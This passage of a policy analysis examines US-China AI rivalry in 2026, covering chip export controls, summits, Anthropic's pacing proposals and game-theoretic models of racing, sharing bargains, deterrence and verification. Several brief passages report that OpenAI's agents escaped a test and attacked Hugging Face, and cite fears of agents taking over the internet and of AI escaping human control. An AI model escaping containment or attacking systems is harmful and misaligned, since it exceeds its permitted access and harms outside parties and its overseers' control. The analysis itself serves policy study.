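| 26 September | Trump says the United States should not cooperate with China on AI |
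| 23 October | Moonshot starts selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which sets a new record |
| 15 November | The Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to chips |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi attend a summit in Shenzhen |

The September agreement created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration had just started using "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name is less dramatic than it sounds. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the two governments had not made clear which incidents they would report to each other or what those reports would include. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not drift towards global governance (Stan,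 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The day after the announcement, reporters asked Trump about slowing AI down. He said the United States would not slow down, and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He also rejected working with China, saying "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). A week later he again rejected calls to work with China, and announced a voluntary agreement on AI concerns with the heads of six American companies (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026)).

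The November rule closed a gap in the existing controls, under which Chinese companies could not freely import the best American chips but could rent time on them in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use such chips if they supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many American-owned companies are exempt.

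In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

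### Did the closing gap cause the November rule?

Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best American model only 23 days before the Commerce Department issued the rule. The rule could be an example of a closing gap making the leader work harder to keep its advantage. But 23 days is a short time to write a complicated regulation, and Claude Fable 5.2 had already widened the gap again. Chinese companies had also relied on rented chips for about two years.

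Trump's explanation was that the American lead was large. This seems to conflict with models, such as Roussel and colleagues', in which a comfortable lead makes restraint easier. But their model assumes that the leader takes the danger of losing control seriously. Trump said he didn't, and a leader who sees no danger has nothing to gain from using the lead to be careful.

His remarks fit lead maintenance, since he said he wanted to keep things as they were. The rule fits less well, because it restricted rentals but left in place Nvidia's licences to sell H200 chips to China.

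### Did hostility cause it?

Hostility can easily explain why controls tightened despite the warm summits, because relations had not really improved. The two countries were still arguing about trade and Taiwan when Xi visited Washington, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). On this view, the rule is better evidence of the state of relations than the summits are, because it cost American companies business, while leaders can be polite without giving anything up.

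The rule's wording offers some support for hostility as a cause. It applies to companies from any country under an American arms embargo, including Iran and North Korea, which are both far from the frontier in AI. British and Japanese companies can rent the same chips without causing their suppliers this problem. The officials who wrote the rule therefore defined its targets by their relations with the United States rather than their capability. But they may have reused a convenient legal list, since everyone understood that the target was China.

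This explanation can become impossible to disprove. If every new control counts as evidence of higher hostility and friendly words never count as evidence of lower hostility, hostility will always seem to explain controls. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence that hostility stayed high, such as military incidents or the disputes over Taiwan. These suggest that hostility remained considerable, but they don't explain why the rule came in November rather than July.

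### Insecurity and domestic politics

The security dilemma can explain how relations improved while controls tightened, even if everyone was sincere. Both leaders may have wanted to prevent an accident while fearing what the other country would do with better AI. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). The Chinese government probably saw it as another attempt to hold China back and a good reason to build more chips at home. This cycle could continue without either government becoming more hostile.

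Nothing the two sides agreed to in September or November would have reduced these fears much. An incident channel may help after something has gone wrong, but it does not let either side check what the other is developing. Trump is again the main difficulty for this explanation, because he talked much more about winning than about being afraid.

Domestic politics best explains the timing of the strict rule. Within a week of the Democratic victory, leaks drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation for supplying computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group says the Commerce Department had reportedly paused that investigation after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had argued against tighter controls, resigned. Morrison Foerster notes that people expected the new Congress to examine the administration's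 handling of chip exports closely. Issuing a strict rule before that scrutiny began was a sensible precaution.

Rivalry between factions does not fully explain these events, because the same official was negotiating with China and restricting it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, although the Commerce Department normally handles such rules. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the work on the incident channel in September. He presumably saw no contradiction. He may have thought the United States could talk more safely from a stronger position, or that China would tolerate the rule because it wanted the summit to succeed.

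The rule may also change the gap that each side is reacting to. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage in computing power from six times to twelve in 2027. By 2030 it could be anywhere from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the wait between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its rented chips. By Raschka's method, China's lag would grow every day of that wait. A future analyst might then see a wide gap followed by a change in Chinese behaviour, and overlook the hostility and the American scandal that helped widen the gap.

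The incident channel may eventually be a better measure of trust than the summits were. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke out of a test and attacked computers in another country, as OpenAI's did in July, an early report from Beijing could help the United States limit the damage. But it would also reveal something about China's capabilities and might give Washington a reason for new restrictions. A government that expected its rival to use the information against it would delay reporting for as long as it could.

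## Whether to widen the lead or reduce hostility

In autumn 2026, the United States was trying to widen its lead over China with chip controls while holding talks to make the competition less dangerous. Those policies can work against each other. A leader should keep its best technology to itself if a narrow gap causes racing, but doing so may make the race worse if hostility is the cause, because the laggard will see it as an attack.

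In the model by Armstrong's group, the leader's level of safety is the gap divided by the laggard's enmity. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5. Controls that doubled the gap would allow complete safety if enmity stayed the same, but would leave safety at 0.5 if they also doubled enmity. Nobody knows how much real controls affect either, so people who accept the same model can still disagree about policy.

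### Using a lead to buy time

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for a larger American lead since at least January 2025. In an essay that month, which ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes, his argument was mainly about power. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, he wrote, both countries would have powerful AI, but China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time.

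By September 2026, Amodei also wanted time for safety work. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might go wrong.

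His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Without China's cooperation, the American lead limits how much time the plan can gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose American companies are four months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead will last eight months, in which the Americans will make four months' progress. Slowing down will have given them four extra months, the same length as their original lead.

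Recent estimates put the American lead at two to ten months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. Export controls are supposed to make up the difference. If they slowed Chinese progress to three-quarters of its normal speed, the lead in this example would last 16 months and the Americans would gain eight. Chinese companies that learn by distilling American models might also slow down when those models improved more slowly, so the same lead could give the Americans more time than the example suggests.

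Anthropic has repeatedly pressed for chip controls. Tarun Chhabra (2025), one of its executives, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company asked for tighter controls and complained that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation. Chip controls do little to stop distillation, so that complaint is a stronger argument for better protection of models than for withholding chips.

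### How China might respond

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also interviewed three researchers about the essay. One, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei was asking for restrictions to hold China back even though he accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Another, Xiao Qian, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

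The ministry and a state newspaper would probably have criticised any American call for chip controls, so their reaction does not show that the essay made China more hostile. But Xiang's objection is hard to answer, because a request to slow down together is less attractive when it comes with a plan to make the other side slow down more.

There was some resentment inside Chinese companies too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who expected AI to match him at his speciality within a year. He wrote that he kept working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The first reason is ordinary competition, which would apply even if every company were Chinese, while the second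 is closer to hostility, though towards a company rather than a country.

A large American lead might also provoke China to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. American officials may make such a move more likely when they justify controls by saying that AGI would bring a lasting advantage.

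Bauschard also asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. A country with the best model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers before it can build drones. If China is stronger in those, a few months' lead in models may protect the United States less than Amodei suggests and still be large enough to alarm China.

### Whether leaders use a lead for safety

The case for buying time also assumes that the leader will use the time well. Anthropic has done so to some extent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive says it has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission.

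These are a company's own descriptions of its sacrifices, and it has kept releasing leading models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. Amodei responds partly that a leading company has more influence over the others' safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

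A national lead doesn't give any single company room to slow down. If three American companies are within weeks of each other and all are six months ahead of China, each can lose only a few weeks before falling behind the others. They could use the rest of the lead only by slowing down together. Amodei acknowledges this when he asks for government support for coordination, and his November essay proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI has also proposed pacing.

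American politicians have shown less interest in using the lead to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump cited the size of the lead as a reason not to work with China. A wider lead might make it easier to slow down, but it could equally convince politicians that the current approach is working.

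The purpose of a lead can also change. The Cairo Review describes how American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI in general, but later worried mainly about its use by China. A policy of seeking a lead to make time for safety could likewise become an effort to stay ahead for its own sake.

The disagreement over controls depends heavily on what the leader would do with its lead. Suppose an agreement to slow AI is worth 10, a race with a narrow American lead is worth 1, and a race with a wide lead is worth 3 because the leader uses part of it to work on safety. If the chance of an agreement without controls is 30 per cent, controls are worthwhile as long as they leave that chance above 10 per cent. If the leader would mostly use a wide lead to race, making it worth only 1.5, the chance must stay above about 26 per cent. The more cautious someone expects the leader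 to be, the more damage to diplomacy they can accept from controls.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against a country's own interest, even if the country wins. The paper defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others, which includes avoiding rules that would slow one's own developers and trying to slow competitors. Export controls can therefore be part of racing, though controls that made time for safety work might not be.

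They list five possible catastrophes: AI that escapes control, misuse of AI that works as intended, preventive war, a series of disruptions that eventually makes society collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. Solving the technical problem of making AI follow human intentions would prevent only the first. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutional changes, and a legislature can't work ten times faster just because AI is improving ten times faster.

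Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Many researchers test whether models have dangerous abilities, but a warning helps only if the developer can stop. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that better models are more informative to study and can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but expect competitors to put most of that help into improving capabilities.

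They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. This might require a lead of many generations of AI, which would be hard to build while other governments could steal the leader's models. They illustrate the result with payoffs for two countries. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

On these numbers, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so they say that racing no longer dominates. But a country that holds back still loses if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of holding back when the country races, restraint is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 47 per cent. If cooperation had benefits of its own that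 raised the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the threshold would fall to 35 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying heavily on the exact payoffs, and they think human extinction might be far worse than a rival's victory. They also say the world is not yet in a race to AGI, partly because governments invest relatively little in leading models. This claim was more convincing in 2025 than after the events of autumn 2026, although companies still provide most of the money.

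### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could try to stop a race by giving the laggard something to lose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader regularly shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not making weapons.

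In the model, two states do research that brings immediate benefits and may eventually lead to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Each round of research may also cause an accident that harms both. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the two states race from then on.

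Simple payments can fail where this bargain succeeds. A laggard that takes money instead of knowledge falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes. Eventually it is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to start racing before then. The leader expects this and stops paying earlier still, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

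Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to make its threat believable. Sharing has the greatest advantage over payments when ordinary discoveries are frequent but the final breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are rare, payments can last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases only payments work.

One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows why the size of the gap matters. Each side that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery per round, and a tenth of discoveries at the frontier produce transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. The figures below are calculated from the model's equations and cover all future rounds, with later rounds discounted. Gains and losses are measured in multiples of the cost of one round of research.

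| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | What the leader loses by provoking a race | What the laggard gets from racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 11.7 | 1.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 9.3 | −4.7 | Both keep the bargain |
| 3 | 17% | 8.1 | −8.2 | The leader stops sharing |

The leader would gain about 8.6 by keeping a discovery to itself, so it shares only if it would lose more than that by provoking a race. The laggard gets −2.4 from the bargain, mainly because it will eventually lose, but it accepts when racing would be worse. The bargain fails at a gap of one because the laggard is too close to give up, and at a gap of three because the leader is safe enough not to share.

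The bargain depends on high stakes. If the penalty for losing were only 1 instead of 4, provoking a race would reduce the leader's payoff by about 7.4 even at a gap of one, so the leader would never share. If the penalty were 8, the laggard would hold out longer, and the bargain would work only at a gap of three. The penalty reflects hostility as well as the power of the technology. More hostile rivals might therefore need a larger gap to strike this bargain, and the gap that suits them could change as their relations do.

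When research brings smaller immediate benefits, the middle range disappears, because a laggard that is far enough behind will give up or accept a bargain. If those benefits are very large, no gap will make it do either. This is a serious problem for AI, since no government is likely to tell its companies to stop improving products that earn them money. A narrower agreement might ban only the largest or most autonomous systems and let the laggard keep working on ordinary AI, but the two governments would have to agree on where ordinary AI ends.

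Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical example. At first, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries close to being able to build them objected to a treaty that let a few states keep such weapons and gave everyone else nothing. The final version promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

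Alliances also explain some of this restraint, because countries under American protection had less need of their own bomb. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was meant to trade civilian technology for restraint. Some research has found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although signing the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. Sharing AI knowledge could be riskier still, since a hospital and an army may be able to use the same model.

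In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If they are right, China would also reject Stafford and Trager's bargain, because it guarantees that the leader gets transformative AI first. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling, which would hold China back, and to give up throttling in exchange for a mutual pacing deal. The threat would give China a reason to agree, but it could also increase hostility and convince China to depend less on the United States.

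### Deterring a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could prevent such a breakthrough by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed at dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the sabotage would range from covert interference to military attack as a last resort. If every government believed the threat, none would start a project that it expected others to sabotage.

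The strategy limits how far the leader can get ahead, and it assumes the gap is still small enough for the laggard to interfere. A leader that could protect its project completely would have nothing to fear from the laggard. If the leader could protect it against everything except a military attack, the laggard could threaten only that attack, which is its most dangerous option.

Deterrence also assumes a certain level of hostility. Governments must fear a rival's dominance enough to make their threat to attack believable, but be restrained enough not to attack a rival that stays within the limit. They must also agree roughly where the limit is. If Chinese leaders saw superintelligence as science fiction, the United States would have little reason to expect an attack. If American leaders thought China was about to attack anyway, they might strike first.

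Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves further study because it could allow more time for safety work. But they expect any protection to be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that governments would train AI systems to defeat their rivals, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

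### Checking without trusting

Verification means collecting evidence about whether a state is keeping an agreement. It makes a government less uncertain about its rival without requiring it to like or trust that rival. In a trust dilemma, this may be enough to prevent a race, even if the inspections are rather poor. Suppose a government will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is holding back too, and it starts at 50 per cent. If inspectors always clear a state that complies and miss cheating 40 per cent of the time, a clean report raises the government's confidence to 71 per cent, which is above its threshold.

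In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections must be backed by penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing limits on AGI and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Sanctions may not deter a government that expects cheating to bring a decisive advantage.

Some agreements can hold even when one side cannot fully check on the other. Stafford and Trager examined a version of their model in which the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The bargain can still hold if transformative AI is far off or accidents would do serious harm, because the laggard gets the leader's older discoveries without paying for research. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises instead to share something at regular intervals. That can work too, but an unlucky leader may have nothing to share,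 and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

Deterrence requires good information even more than an agreement does. Suppose one in 20 large data centres contains a forbidden project, and a government's intelligence detects 90 per cent of those but also raises false alarms at 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct, so a government that carried out its threats would usually attack a harmless site. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of alarms would be correct.

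Amodei calls outside evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors matter only because governments can punish banks severely. An American non-profit working inside Anthropic may also reassure OpenAI but do less to ease rivalry between states, because Chinese officials have no part in choosing it and little reason to rely on it.

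Better information can also have bad effects. Inspectors might reveal that the laggard is much closer than the leader thought, and in some of the formal models, competitors cut back on safety when they learn they are close. Governments could reduce this danger by checking only whether each side is keeping to a limit, without measuring everything it can do.

### How each policy could fail

The table's effects on hostility are inferences, since nobody has tested most of these policies between AI rivals. The last column lists results that should change supporters' minds.

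| Policy | What it acts on | Likely effect on hostility | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Widens the gap | Raises it, and encourages self-reliance | China catches up using its own chips, or the lead grows but American companies test no more carefully |
| Pacing by the leader alone | Spends part of the gap | Little effect, unless the leader also tries to slow its rival | The lead disappears without a matching improvement in safety |
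| Sharing technology | Keeps the gap steady | Lowers it while both comply | The laggard uses shared knowledge in a forbidden project, or the leader stops sharing |
| Threat of throttling, given up in exchange for pacing | Threatens to widen the gap | Raises it, at least until there is a deal | China refuses to pace and keeps racing despite the threat |
| Threatened sabotage | Limits the leader's advance | Raises it, though the fear may produce restraint | A state passes the limit unpunished, or attacks a rival that was complying |
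| Verification | Reduces uncertainty about both the gap and the rival's intentions | Lowers it gradually if inspections go well | Inspectors miss a major project, or governments keep assuming the worst after clean inspections |

Several of these results would take years to appear, so early success can be misleading. Export controls may widen the gap at once by cutting off chips, while the rival's own chip industry takes a decade to build. A government that judged the controls after two years would see the benefit but miss much of the harm.

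Some policies also interfere with each other. Amodei's November essay supports coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". A leader that did both might begin with a gap that allowed a sharing bargain, then widen it until sharing no longer seemed worthwhile. The controls might also convince China that any agreement was another way to hold it back.

Widening the lead and reducing hostility would be easier to combine if China could end some of the controls by accepting inspections. China would then gain something by complying, and the United States would have a threat it could carry out if China cheated. The United States would have to give up part of its lead in return for better information, and whether that is a good trade depends on whether China can hide a large project.
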